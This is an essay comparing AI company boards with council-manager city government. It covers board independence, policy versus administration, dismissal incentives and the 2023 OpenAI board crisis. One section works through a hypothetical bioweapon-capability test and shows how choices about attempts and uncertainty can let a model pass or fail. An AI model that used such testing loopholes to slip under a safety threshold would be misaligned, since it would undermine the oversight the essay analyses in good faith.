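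Ordinary shareholders are a poor substitute for voters even where their votes count. They have some reason to want caution, because they lose money if an accident ruins the company, but they also lose money if the company delays a profitable product and a competitor releases one first. Someone who owned no shares and died in a pandemic that a model helped to start would be harmed far more than the shareholders, but would have had no say in who sat on the board. In a city, residents whose houses burn down because of poor fire inspections can vote against the council that allowed it, and so can their neighbours.

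Company boards also meet in private. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to disclose so little. OpenAI's agreement with California requires an annual public report on progress towards its mission, but the company writes the report. Voters in Bell could act once a newspaper published the right figures. If a newspaper published evidence that an AI company's directors were ignoring warnings, its readers could complain to the directors, the trustees or an attorney general, but they could not vote against any of the directors.

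### The case for a board that nobody elects

An AI company is arguably better off without an electorate, because voters and shareholders reward results they can see soon, and the benefit of preventing a rare disaster may never be visible. A trustee who owns no shares and does not face election can approve a costly delay without worrying about short-term results.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein looked for evidence in companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in Denmark and also have self-perpetuating boards. Most studies have found that these companies do about as well financially as comparable ones, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. Conventional theory predicts worse results, because neither shareholders nor donors can discipline the people in charge. The evidence on social harm is thinner, but suggests that foundation-owned companies do at least as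 well as others. One explanation is that directors who don't fear shareholders are freer to think about the distant future.

Cities' experience also gives some reason to doubt elections, because turnout is often low in council–manager cities, as it was in Bell's charter election. If AI companies let the public vote for directors, most people might not vote, and well-organised interests could choose the winners.

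Still, the Danish evidence, like the research on cities, covers ordinary performance and is little help in assessing hazards that have never occurred. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also recognise that isolation makes it hard to correct a board that neglects its mission through self-dealing, incompetence or a mistaken view of what the mission requires. A mistaken view is especially worrying at an AI company, where sincere people disagree about whether it is safer to slow down or to stay ahead of less careful rivals. A self-perpetuating board that gets this wrong will tend to appoint successors who agree with it.

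The argument requires the board to be independent of management as well as investors. Anthropic's trustees come reasonably close, though there are doubts about who can overrule them. The Foundation's board falls short because nine of its eleven members help to run the company they are supposed to control, so shielding them from elections mostly protects the company's existing leadership.

Childs did not want voters to elect or remove the manager directly, and critics have objected to this ever since. He answered the charge that an appointed manager was undemocratic by letting voters elect and remove the council. The public can neither elect nor remove the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies lack the voter control that Childs used to justify an appointed manager.

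### Two boards, and other remedies

Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that Delaware create a legal category called the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation", with two boards, following the German model. One would manage the company, and the other would provide technical oversight. The law would also require checkpoints in the development of AI systems. Carter argues that voluntary arrangements such as Anthropic's can't withstand the commercial pressure on AI companies, so the duties should be set by law.

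In a large German company, a supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, and nobody may sit on both. The same rule at American AI companies would remove Sam Altman and Dario and Daniela Amodei from the boards that supervise them. A similar rule for the boards of OpenAI's Foundation and its company would mean that the nine directors who sit on both could no longer do so. This reform would do more than any other proposed to restore the separation between a council and its manager.

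The German model is also worse than the city model because a supervisory board can normally dismiss a manager mid-term only for good cause, such as a serious breach of duty or a shareholder vote of no confidence. Childs opposed that kind of job security for city managers. A board worried about a catastrophe may have to act on a suspicion it can't yet prove, and a chief executive who can demand proof can carry on in the meantime. An American version should keep dismissal at will.

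A second board would not give the public a vote either. In Germany's largest companies, shareholders and employees each choose half of the supervisory board, and the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, breaks ties. If Meta adopted the same rules, Zuckerberg would choose the shareholders' half. Volkswagen had employees on its supervisory board while it sold cars with software that cheated emissions tests. A Delaware law would also bind only companies registered there, and SpaceX moved its registration to Texas in 2024. A federal charter, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein also discuss, would be harder to avoid.

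Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, suggest the smaller change of requiring AI startups, through corporate law, to have a safety committee on the board. This would make some directors clearly responsible for safety. But whoever elects the rest of the board would also elect the committee's members, so a controlling founder could replace them if they became inconvenient.

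McDonnell and Rozenshtein would instead change who chooses the directors. They suggest that regulators might appoint one or a few directors or observers, and that employees or AI safety organisations might choose others. They oppose a government majority, because a few seats would let regulators learn what the company is doing and influence its decisions without controlling it. A single public director could not dismiss a chief executive, but could ask for documents, argue with colleagues and force them to vote on an awkward question. The benefit would depend on whether the law let that director report findings to the regulator. An extra seat helps little when everyone on the inside has a reason to keep quiet, as on Bell's council. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that new governance structures could give regulators a false sense of security and lead them to supervise companies less.

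OpenAI could make the most useful change without new legislation. The Foundation could appoint enough directors from outside the company to form a majority of its own board, and that majority could replace the company's directors without needing those directors' votes. In 2025, Not For Private Gain called for a related change, in which the Foundation would have its own chief executive, independent of the company, and Altman would be ineligible for the post. An independent majority would still choose its own successors, so the public would be relying on the first group to choose well.

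## Where policy ends and operations begin

A board that is independent of its chief executive still has to decide which questions to settle itself and which to leave to management. In council–manager cities, councils are supposed to make policy and managers to carry it out, though managers have never kept strictly to that division. It is even harder to apply in an AI company, where a choice about how to test a model can determine how much danger the public faces.

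### Wilson and Goodnow

Woodrow Wilson wrote *The Study of Administration* (1887) as a political scientist, long before he became president. Political parties were giving government jobs to their supporters, and Wilson wanted to free public offices from party control. He argued that "administrative questions are not political questions" and that politicians should set administrators' tasks and then leave their offices alone. He borrowed a test from the jurist Johann Bluntschli, who defined politics as the state's activity in "things great and universal" and administration as its activity in "individual and small things". By this test, a legislature makes policy when it imposes a tax, and an official administers that policy by working out what one household owes.

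Wilson expected administrators to use their judgment. He drew the line between "general plans and special means", and thought an official should have a will of his own in choosing the means, as a cook decides how to manage the ovens. He argued that large powers make officials less dangerous, because the public can see whom to praise or blame, whereas an official with a small share of power can hide. Childs later made much the same case for the city manager. Wilson also admitted that the line was hard to find, and that anyone tracing it through the departments of a real government would have to run it "up hill and down dale".

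Goodnow's *Politics and Administration* (1900) defined politics as the expression of the state's will and administration as the execution of it. He thought people could tell the two functions apart, but that no government had ever given either one entirely to a single body. Legislatures supervise how officials carry out the law, and officials usually settle the law's details, which must conform to the legislature's general principles.

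The release of an AI model fits neither account well. By Bluntschli's test it is an individual matter, since it concerns one product on one date, but it isn't a small one if the model could help somebody start a pandemic. Wilson's examples of administration included delivering the mail and assessing taxes, where an official who gets one case wrong harms few people. Goodnow's account fits poorly because executives can safely fill in the details of a principle only if it is definite enough for somebody to notice when they depart from it.

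### Svara's four levels

James Svara, a political scientist who surveyed city officials for decades, thought two categories were too few. He divided a city's decisions into four levels and gave the council and the manager a part in each (Svara 1990).

| Level | Typical decisions in a city | Council's share | Manager's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | What the city is for, which services it offers, how heavily it taxes | Most of it | Advice and analysis |
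| Policy | Local laws, the budget, new programmes | About half: debates, amends and approves | About half: recommends and drafts |
| Administration | How to put a programme into effect, such as where to build a fire station | A smaller part: oversees and takes up complaints | Most of it |
| Management | Staffing, contracts, equipment and procedures | Very little: suggestions, and the manager's appraisal | Nearly all of it |

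The council's share shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom but never disappears. For example, the site of a fire station is a detail of the fire service, but residents care a great deal about it and would soon complain to a council member who took no interest.

Svara at first saw this as a partial defence of the dichotomy. He later came to think that the two sides depended on each other too heavily for that, and called their relationship complementary, meaning that elected officials and administrators have distinct jobs but influence each other's work. The council needs expert advice to make sensible policy, and the manager needs political direction and oversight. *Taking Stock of the Council-Manager Form at 100* (Svara and Nelson, 2008) argues that the form guarantees both. The manager gives the council a professional view on every policy decision, and the council can examine any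 administrative action. In a city with an elected mayor, by contrast, the mayor can limit the advice that reaches the council and shield staff from its scrutiny.

Complementarity describes good city governments well, but it is little help to a board in a dispute. Kimberly Nelson wrote in ICMA's magazine in 2022 that the balance may shift with the preferences, skills and personalities of the people in office. At an AI company those people are a full-time chief executive, often a founder, and directors who mostly have other jobs. A balance that depends on skill and personality will probably tilt towards the chief executive, even if everyone follows the rules.

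### The narrower line that some scholars defend

Montjoy and Watson (1995) defended part of the dichotomy. They distinguished a conceptual line between policy and administration from an institutional line between politics and administration. They accepted that managers help to make policy, so the conceptual line could not guide managers' conduct. But they thought the institutional line was still a good professional standard because it guards against particularism, the use of public power to do favours for particular people. Under that standard, a council can decide that the city will repave its worst streets first, and the manager can argue for or against the idea, but a council member should not call the streets department to get their own street moved up the list.

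Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, thinks Montjoy and Watson's pair of definitions is too simple, but he also separates policy from partisan politics. Administrators do far more policy work than they did in Wilson's time, but Overeem thinks this neither makes them politicians nor weakens the case for keeping party contests out of their offices. He also disputes Svara's claim that the founders of the field never held a strict dichotomy. As early as 1885, Wilson wanted a "sharp line" between political and non-political officers. Still, Overeem agrees that Wilson mainly worried about interference by parties.

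This version suits AI companies better than the original does. The corporate equivalent of the favoured street is a safety rule that somebody relaxes for one model to meet its launch date. Anyone in the company should be free to argue that a threshold is too strict, but not to relax it for a single product.

Wilson and the reformers wanted to protect administrators from the politicians above them, so a city's non-interference rule restrains council members. In an AI company, however, the people with the strongest reasons to hurry a test are usually executives, who answer for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. A board that stays out of operations on principle therefore protects the chief executive from interference by directors, but leaves safety staff exposed to pressure from the chief executive.

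### How much policy city managers make

Managers have had a part in policy from the beginning. In a 1919 commentary on the model charter, which Nelson quotes, the manager was expected to lead by "formulating policies and urging their adoption by council". Nelson and Svara (2015), in *The Roles of Local Government Managers in Theory and Practice*, reviewed a century of definitions and measurements of the job and found a policy role throughout. According to *The Role of City Managers*, the idea of the manager as a mere technician spread in the 1920s, when scholars and elected officials began to worry about how much power managers were accumulating.

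Many managers in 1996 evidently believed in a stricter division of labour with their councils than they practised. In an ICMA survey that year, 96% reported that they identified community needs and initiated policy proposals, but about a third doubted that they should. Nine in ten promoted discussion of policy among council members, although 55% did not consider this desirable.

Svara's surveys suggest that the manager's role was growing. Between 1985 and 1996, the council's rated involvement in setting the city's direction, where it was supposed to dominate, fell from 3.7 to 3.4, while the manager's rose from 3.4 to 3.9. Council members were busiest with immediate matters, scoring 3.7 for resolving residents' complaints and only 2.8 for evaluating how well programmes worked. A board with the same habits would spend its time on the latest controversy and seldom ask whether the company's safety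 tests worked well.

Managers appointed by a council also seem to have more freedom to act than administrators who serve one politician. On a 100-point scale, administrators appointed by a council rated their own influence over the budget at 93, while those appointed by a mayor alone rated theirs at 82. People may overrate their own influence, but the difference makes sense, because a full-time mayor has a programme to pursue, while several part-time council members must agree among themselves before they can direct a manager.

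Formal rules do not fully determine how much a council leaves to its manager. Zhang and Feiock (2010), in *City Managers' Policy Leadership in Council-Manager Cities*, surveyed council–manager cities in Florida and found that it also depended on the mayor's political experience, the manager's professionalism and how closely the manager's preferences matched the council's. Eskridge, in *City Managers*, found that the manager's ideology had a significant effect on city spending. Some of that effect may come from the council, since a conservative council is likely to hire a conservative manager. But if a manager's convictions can influence a budget that residents can read and contest, a chief executive's convictions about AI risk will probably influence a safety framework at least as much.

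Defenders of the dichotomy say that a clean division of labour makes administrators more accountable and better at planning. Demir and Nyhan (2008), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, tested this claim more formally using a nationwide survey of managers in council–manager governments. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for checking whether a set of predicted relationships fits the data as a whole, and did not find the predicted tendencies. Demir's doctoral dissertation, *Neutral competence, political guidance and administrative autonomy* (2005), had already failed to confirm the theory's internal logic with the same method. For *The Complementarity View*, Demir analysed another national survey of managers, whose answers mostly fitted a continuum running from politics to management.

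These results count against the dichotomy as a description of city government. They are weaker evidence on whether a strict line would work, because few cities enforce one. The evidence also comes from managers, who may like to think of themselves as the council's partners, and council members might remember the same meetings differently.

ICMA, the managers' own association, rejects a strict separation between policy and administration. Its code of ethics requires members to submit policy proposals to elected officials and advise them on the options. Nelson recalls an experienced manager telling newcomers that he never gave his council policy advice, and points out that this would breach the code. Another article in ICMA's magazine calls the usual formula, in which the council sets policy and the executive implements it, far too simple. Jason Grant, ICMA's director of advocacy, says the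 council and manager share the work of policy and administration, but the council has final authority over what the city should achieve and the manager over how to run the government to achieve it.

Grant's rule is probably the best short statement of how cities operate. It works when a council can choose the end without understanding the means, but in AI model testing the two often can't be separated.

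### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a company's board has approved a safety framework that requires the company to add strong protections before releasing a model that could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A new model seems close to that threshold. The protections would take two months to build, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Nobody can measure "substantially help" directly, so the safety staff turn it into a test. They write 50 laboratory-planning tasks and decide that a model crosses the threshold if it completes 60% of them. On the first run, the model completes 28, or 56%. The table shows three ways competent staff could run the test and interpret the score. The figures are hypothetical.

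| How staff run and interpret the test | Result | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task; the score alone decides | 56% | No |
| The same run, but the model counts as over unless the test rules it out | Probably between 42% and 70% | Yes |
| Five attempts at each task, with a search tool; the score alone decides | 68% | Yes |

The second row differs from the first only in how it treats uncertainty. With only fifty tasks, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true ability could be above 60%. Somebody has to decide whether to resolve that uncertainty in favor of the company or the public.

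The third row depends on how hard the staff probe the model. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Which figure is right depends on the attacker. Somebody who can recognise a correct answer can keep trying until one appears, while a novice who can't may follow the first wrong answer. Choosing the number of attempts therefore requires an assumption about whom the company is protecting people from, even though it looks like a technical decision.

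The board's policy is the same in all three rows, but the company releases the model immediately in one and waits two months in the other two. Svara's levels help show who made the decision.

At the level of mission, the company decided to build models that might have such abilities and to accept some danger to strangers in return for the benefits. Svara's scheme would give most of that decision to the board. But in a company still run by its founders, the founders may have made it before most of the directors joined.

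The wording of the threshold is policy. Management probably drafted it and the directors approved it, roughly as a city manager drafts a budget and the council adopts it. The directors left the practical meaning of "substantially" to whoever wrote the test, though they may have discussed the word at length.

Choosing the tasks, the pass mark and the number of attempts is administration, as is judging the result, and the manager's share of administration is supposed to be much larger. Yet these decisions determined whether the model was over the threshold, so they settled the question the directors thought they had settled when they approved the framework.

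Even a decision at the lowest level, management, could have determined the outcome. Thorough testing takes time because staff may need to train a copy of the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, or have biologists spend weeks trying to get better answers from it. If the launch schedule allows only a few days for testing, staff may manage only one attempt at each task, and the model will pass. Whoever set the schedule would then have made a major safety decision, perhaps without knowing it.

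No one clearly accepted the remaining risk. The directors approved a general rule before this model existed. The safety staff reported a score, and the chief executive released a model that had passed the company's own test. If the model later helped someone kill people, each could truthfully say that they had done their part and that the judgment belonged to someone else. According to Nelson, Svara thought the dichotomy survived partly because it lets elected officials blame administrators for unpopular decisions. Overeem adds that politicians and administrators can hide behind it at the same time, though he notes nobody has tested this explanation empirically.

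Svara's levels run from the general to the particular. In a city, the general decisions are usually also the most important, so a council that concentrates on mission and policy will catch most of what it needs to. When it misses an important detail, such as a badly placed fire station, residents complain. At an AI company, when a model is close to a danger threshold, a detail such as the number of attempts in a test can matter as much as the framework itself, and no outsider knows enough to complain about it.

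### Charter rule and company custom

A city's charter sets part of the boundary between policy and operations in law. The City of Milford's *Roles and Responsibilities in the Council Manager Form of Government* (2024) quotes the National Civic League's model charter, under which the council, once it has chosen a manager, "devolves all direct administrative authority upon him". The council can still direct the manager on almost any subject. But the non-interference rule stops its members from giving orders to the fire chief, and where the charter lets the manager appoint department heads, the council cannot appoint them. Changing the charter usually requires a vote of the residents.

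The directors of a Delaware company face no such barrier. OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered in Delaware, whose corporation law puts a company's business under the board's authority unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Directors may manage the business themselves or have others manage it under their direction. Almost all delegate, because they lack the time and knowledge to run a large company. A board that has delegated authority by resolution can normally take it back the same way at its next meeting. A single director, like a single council member, can't command staff, but a majority of the board could lawfully choose the pass mark in the example, order five attempts at each task, or instruct the head of safety without going through the chief executive.

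A company's board has more legal power over operational details than a city council has, so a director who says that model testing is an operational matter is describing a custom rather than a legal limit. Goodnow described American state legislatures that had no administrative control over the officials who enforced their laws, and so could only write more detailed laws and trust the courts to apply them. A board doesn't have to rely on detailed rules alone, because it can demand the test results and decide for itself.

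Directors have good reasons to use this power sparingly. Wilson compared the public's supervision of daily administrative detail to "a rustic handling delicate machinery", and directors without technical training could easily choose a worse test than their staff would. Interference also makes it less clear who is responsible. If the directors choose the test and it misses a danger, they can hardly dismiss the chief executive for the choice.

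However, blame is useful mainly when people will have another chance to get the decision right. When a hazard might kill thousands of people the first time it appears, choosing the right test matters more than knowing who is at fault for a bad one. This is a reason for directors to settle a few technical questions in advance and leave the rest to people who understand them.

### Policy precise enough to administer

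A council can tell its manager that fire engines must reach 90% of fires within six minutes. Council members need to know little about firefighting to set that target, and the manager can decide where to station the engines. After a year, anyone can check whether the department met the target.

AI companies' boards do not appear to have set anything comparable for catastrophic risk. In a review of twelve safety frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining tolerable risk. A board may have adopted a more exact standard in private. If not, management has to decide how much danger is acceptable whenever it interprets a test, and the directors have no standard of their own for judging its decisions.

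A numerical limit would help less than it might seem. Suppose the board required a model to have less than one chance in a million per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. The rule is clear, but no test can measure so small a probability for a kind of attack that has never happened. Staff would have to estimate it from a chain of assumptions, and executives who wanted to release the model could look for assumptions that put the estimate under the limit. The fire department's target works because fires are common and people can time the engines.

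Directors don't need to be biologists or programmers to be precise about other things. They can decide what kind of attacker the company should assume, and require testers to probe a model as persistently as that attacker would. They can require board approval for any change to a pass mark after someone has seen the model's score. They can also decide whether an unclear test result counts for or against the model. These are judgments about risk to the public, so there is little reason to leave them to technical staff, and they are definite enough for an auditor to check whether management complied.

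In the example, a rule that a model counts as over the threshold unless the test rules it out would have delayed the release even with only one attempt at each task. With 50 tasks, a model that completed more than 23 (46%) would count as over the 60% threshold because of the margin of error. Directors should know this before they vote, because they might otherwise adopt a much tougher policy than they intended.

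The same rule would also give the chief executive a reason to pay for better testing. With 500 tasks of the same kind, the margin of error would shrink to about four points, and a model that completed 55% of them would pass. Under the more lenient rule, which considers only the score, a small, hurried test costs less and holds up fewer releases. The directors could see which kind of test their policy encourages without designing the tests themselves.

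## What the power to dismiss can control

A board that has written a clear safety policy still has to make its chief executive follow it. The threat of dismissal, which Childs thought would be enough, works only if the chief executive expects the board to carry it out. A city can replace its manager with little disruption. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it almost lost the company, and he was chief executive again within five days.

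### The arithmetic of a threat

Suppose a chief executive could gain by departing from the board's safety policy, for example by cutting a test short so that a product reaches the market before a rival's. Let G be the executive's personal gain and L what a dismissal would cost them in pay, shares, influence and reputation. Let p be the chance that the board finds out, and q the chance that it then dismisses the executive and the dismissal holds. An executive who weighs only personal gain and loss will depart from the policy when

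G > p × q × L

A board dismisses its chief executive only when it expects the harm this would prevent to outweigh the drawbacks. These include severance pay, lost staff and customers, months of confusion, and any unpleasantness the directors suffer personally. Dismissal can prevent only future harm, so if any likely successor would give in to the same commercial pressure, it would prevent little, however bad the breach was.

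The cost of dismissal, C, affects the executive's behaviour through q. In an invented example, the executive would gain $10 million from the shortened test and lose $100 million if dismissed, and the board has an even chance of finding out. Minor breaches are common and serious ones rare, so the example assumes that the harm the board could avoid, H, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $200 million. The chance that H exceeds C is then e^(−C/200), with C in millions of dollars. The example also assumes that nine in ten dismissals hold.

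| Cost of dismissal (C) | Chance that the board dismisses, once it knows | q | Executive's expected loss (p × q × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 78% | 70% | $35 million |
| $200 million | 37% | 33% | $17 million |
| $1 billion | 0.7% | 0.6% | $300,000 |
| $2 billion | 0.005% | 0.004% | $2,000 |

The executive follows the policy in the first two rows and ignores it in the last two, although the board has the same legal power and information in all four. Other assumptions would make the drop gentler or steeper. A more damaging dismissal is probably also more likely to be reversed, so q would fall faster than it does in the table.

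A high C also gives an executive a reason to move in small steps. If a dismissal costs $1 billion, a board that judges each breach separately will tolerate one that does $100 million of harm, and then another, until the executive has made a dozen changes that the directors would never have accepted together. The directors can avoid this by using the whole series of breaches to judge how the executive is likely to act in the future. But a dismissal over many small breaches is hard to explain to outsiders.

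For catastrophic risks, H should in principle be enormous. If a chief executive's habits raise the chance of an accident that kills a million people by one in a thousand, the expected loss is a thousand lives. At roughly the value American regulators use, $10 million a life, that is $10 billion, more than any cost in the table. A board that believed the estimate and gave full weight to strangers' lives would dismiss the executive. However, the executive can dispute the estimate, which nobody can prove, while the directors will see the cost of a dismissal within days.

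### How often boards and councils dismiss

American boards rarely dismiss their chief executives. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the Wharton School, said in an interview for The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) that boards dismiss about 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives a year. He pointed out that it's impossible to tell from this figure alone whether boards are too lenient, because nobody knows how many chief executives deserve to be dismissed.

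*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and decides each year whether a replacement would be worth the cost. For the model to produce as few dismissals as real boards do, that cost had to be at least $200 million for the average company. Most of it reflected entrenchment, meaning directors' reluctance to act for reasons of their own, rather than money that shareholders would lose. This cost is C in the calculation above, so ordinary boards already behave as if they were in its second row.

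AI companies are probably further down the table. At the time of the 2026 trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If a dismissal reduced that by 1%, the loss would be $8.5 billion, more than forty times Taylor's figure.

Dismissals of city managers are harder to count, partly because a manager who has lost the council's support often resigns before it votes. Estimates of the share of departures that happen under pressure range from a few per cent to about half. Managers stay in a post for about seven years on average, similar to the chief executive of a large company.

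Kansas City had 15 permanent managers between 1926 and March 2025, and the council dismissed or forced out nearly half of them, according to KCUR's *Brian Platt is out after 4 years* (2025). If "nearly half" means seven, the rate was about 7% a year, more than three times the rate Taylor gave for chief executives. The Kansas City count includes managers who resigned under pressure, and one city with a turbulent history can't represent thousands of others, but its councils were clearly willing to dismiss managers.

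Frequent dismissals give a council control over its managers only if obeying makes a manager less likely to be dismissed. Suppose a council dismisses 10% of the managers who ignore its policy, but also 8% of those who follow it, because newly elected members want to choose their own manager. Following the policy then reduces a manager's risk of dismissal by only two percentage points.

Some evidence from cities suggests that managers' job security depends partly on things other than their performance. *Turnover among city administrators* (2008) followed 143 large council–manager cities from 1987 to 1999 and linked managers' departures to political conflict as well as economic change. In a review of the research, ICMA reports that taxes, debt and bond ratings have no significant effect on turnover. A manager who looks after the city's credit may therefore be no more likely to keep the job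 than one who neglects it. The same review reports that managers stay about a month longer for each extra percentage point of residents in poverty, although the poverty rate has little to do with how well they do the job.

Some dismissals may still follow failures that these measures miss. But frequent dismissal is also compatible with the first prediction drawn from city government, that a manager will respond to whoever controls the majority. According to KCUR, Kansas City went through four permanent and six interim managers between 1959 and 1963, while remnants of the Pendergast machine tried to recover power. Being able to dismiss managers easily helped that faction as much as it would have helped reformers.

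### November 2023

OpenAI's board had unusually strong legal powers in 2023. The nonprofit's directors controlled its profit-making subsidiary and chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to the subsidiary and held 49% of it, but had no right to appoint or remove a director. Sam Altman, the chief executive, could not replace the directors on his own, as a chief executive who controls the shareholder votes can.

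The board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

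The directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call at noon the next day. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Brockman, who lost his seat on the board, left the company in protest.

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did, and declared its commitment to OpenAI that day. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors privately pressed for his return. Many employees also had money at stake, because Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

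On Sunday 19 November the directors told staff that they stood by the decision. They replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Field puts the final count above 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had signed the dismissal four days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in removing Altman.

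The board gave way on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

Microsoft's offer reduced Altman's loss, since he could continue the same work with many of the same colleagues at one of the richest companies in the world. The board had faced a difficult few months after dismissing him, but now it might lose nearly the whole staff. The offer also made the dismissal much less likely to last. The directors had no vote or legal power to stop any of this.

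### What the witnesses swore

Many details of that week became public in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawyers therefore had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, but the people they questioned about the dismissal had taken part in it and testified under oath.

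Newsday reported that Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman said and had heard from senior leaders about a "toxic culture" in which others copied him. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and spent months collecting evidence, and that he called the dismissal a "Hail Mary".

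Murati's recorded testimony supported much of the directors' complaint about Altman but not their decision to dismiss him. She said he told different people opposite things, set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a more serious example, in which Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She testified that this was untrue. Yet she described her concerns as entirely about management and had wanted him to stay. In Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she recalls fearing that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

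Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and put the dispute down to misunderstandings. He said he had felt betrayed. He also said he could have had an easier and richer life at Microsoft, but returned because he cared about OpenAI's mission and its people. When Musk's lawyer pressed him about accusations of dishonesty, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he was unaware of some of the accusations, Wang reports.

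The lawyer also played a 2024 recording in which Altman conceded that the board had the "legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). When OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him, he said that the old board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is legally accurate, so every step of the reversal was formally the board's own decision.

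On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The trial therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled the directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him.

The testimony shows that the directors were trying to get honest information from their chief executive, which they would need before they could enforce any rule. They were not enforcing a particular safety rule or trying to stop a particular release.

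### Why a city manager leaves alone

In March 2025 Kansas City's council dismissed its manager, Brian Platt, after four years. The immediate cause also concerned honesty. A jury had just sided with a former communications director who said the city had punished him for refusing to lie to reporters. A deputy filled in until the council chose a successor. The police, water and rubbish collection departments did not threaten to follow Platt to another city, and it is hard to see how they could have.

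Civil service rules protect many city employees from a new manager, and their pensions give them a reason to stay. A popular manager might take a deputy or two to the next job, but no neighbouring city could offer to hire nine-tenths of the workforce over a weekend. It would also have little for them to do, because much of their work is tied to their own city's streets, pipes and buildings.

A city also keeps its funding when the council dismisses its manager. Property owners still owe their taxes, and lenders hold a claim on the city rather than on its manager. Local businesses that dislike the dismissal can lobby the council or back other candidates at the next election. Even recalling council members takes months, as it did in Bell.

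A city council can also find a replacement more easily, because city managers' jobs are similar enough that one who has done well in another city can take over. An AI company's board has far fewer plausible successors to choose from, and the company's researchers may have joined because of the person the board wants to replace.

Almost none of this protected OpenAI's board. The company's most valuable asset was what its researchers knew, and California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft could offer them money, computers and a licence to use OpenAI's existing technology. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft, as both investor and supplier, and to an "irreplaceable labor force". Microsoft and the employees could both leave, which gave them more power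 over the board than they would have had over a council.

A board can act in advance to limit the damage a dismissal would do. It could prepare a successor whom the researchers respect, and avoid depending on one supplier for computing power. It could also ask a large investor to promise, as a condition of investing, not to hire the staff as a group after a change of leadership. Competition law might not allow a broad promise of that kind, and other AI companies could still recruit the staff. But even a six-month restriction on one investor would have made the November 2023 letter a much weaker threat, because most of the signatories could not have been sure of being hired together.

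### Did the board simply do it badly?

Another explanation of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023 is that the board had enough power but used it incompetently. If so, a better-prepared board could dismiss a chief executive without losing control of the company, and the episode is weak evidence about the limits of dismissal.

A good deal of evidence supports this. The directors gave a vague public reason and no examples, so employees and journalists supplied their own explanations. They surprised the investor whose money and computers the company depended on. They appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision, and replaced her two days later. In their letter, employees attacked "the process" of the dismissal and complained specifically about Murati's replacement. WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to investigate, found that the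 old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or advance notice to the people most affected, and had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion.

Murati's position suggests that preparation might have made a large difference. According to Field, she and Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever had turned it into a 52-page memo. Few employees knew this. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". She wanted the board to justify the dismissal before she would remain as interim chief executive, and didn't realize that her own support would have helped to justify it.

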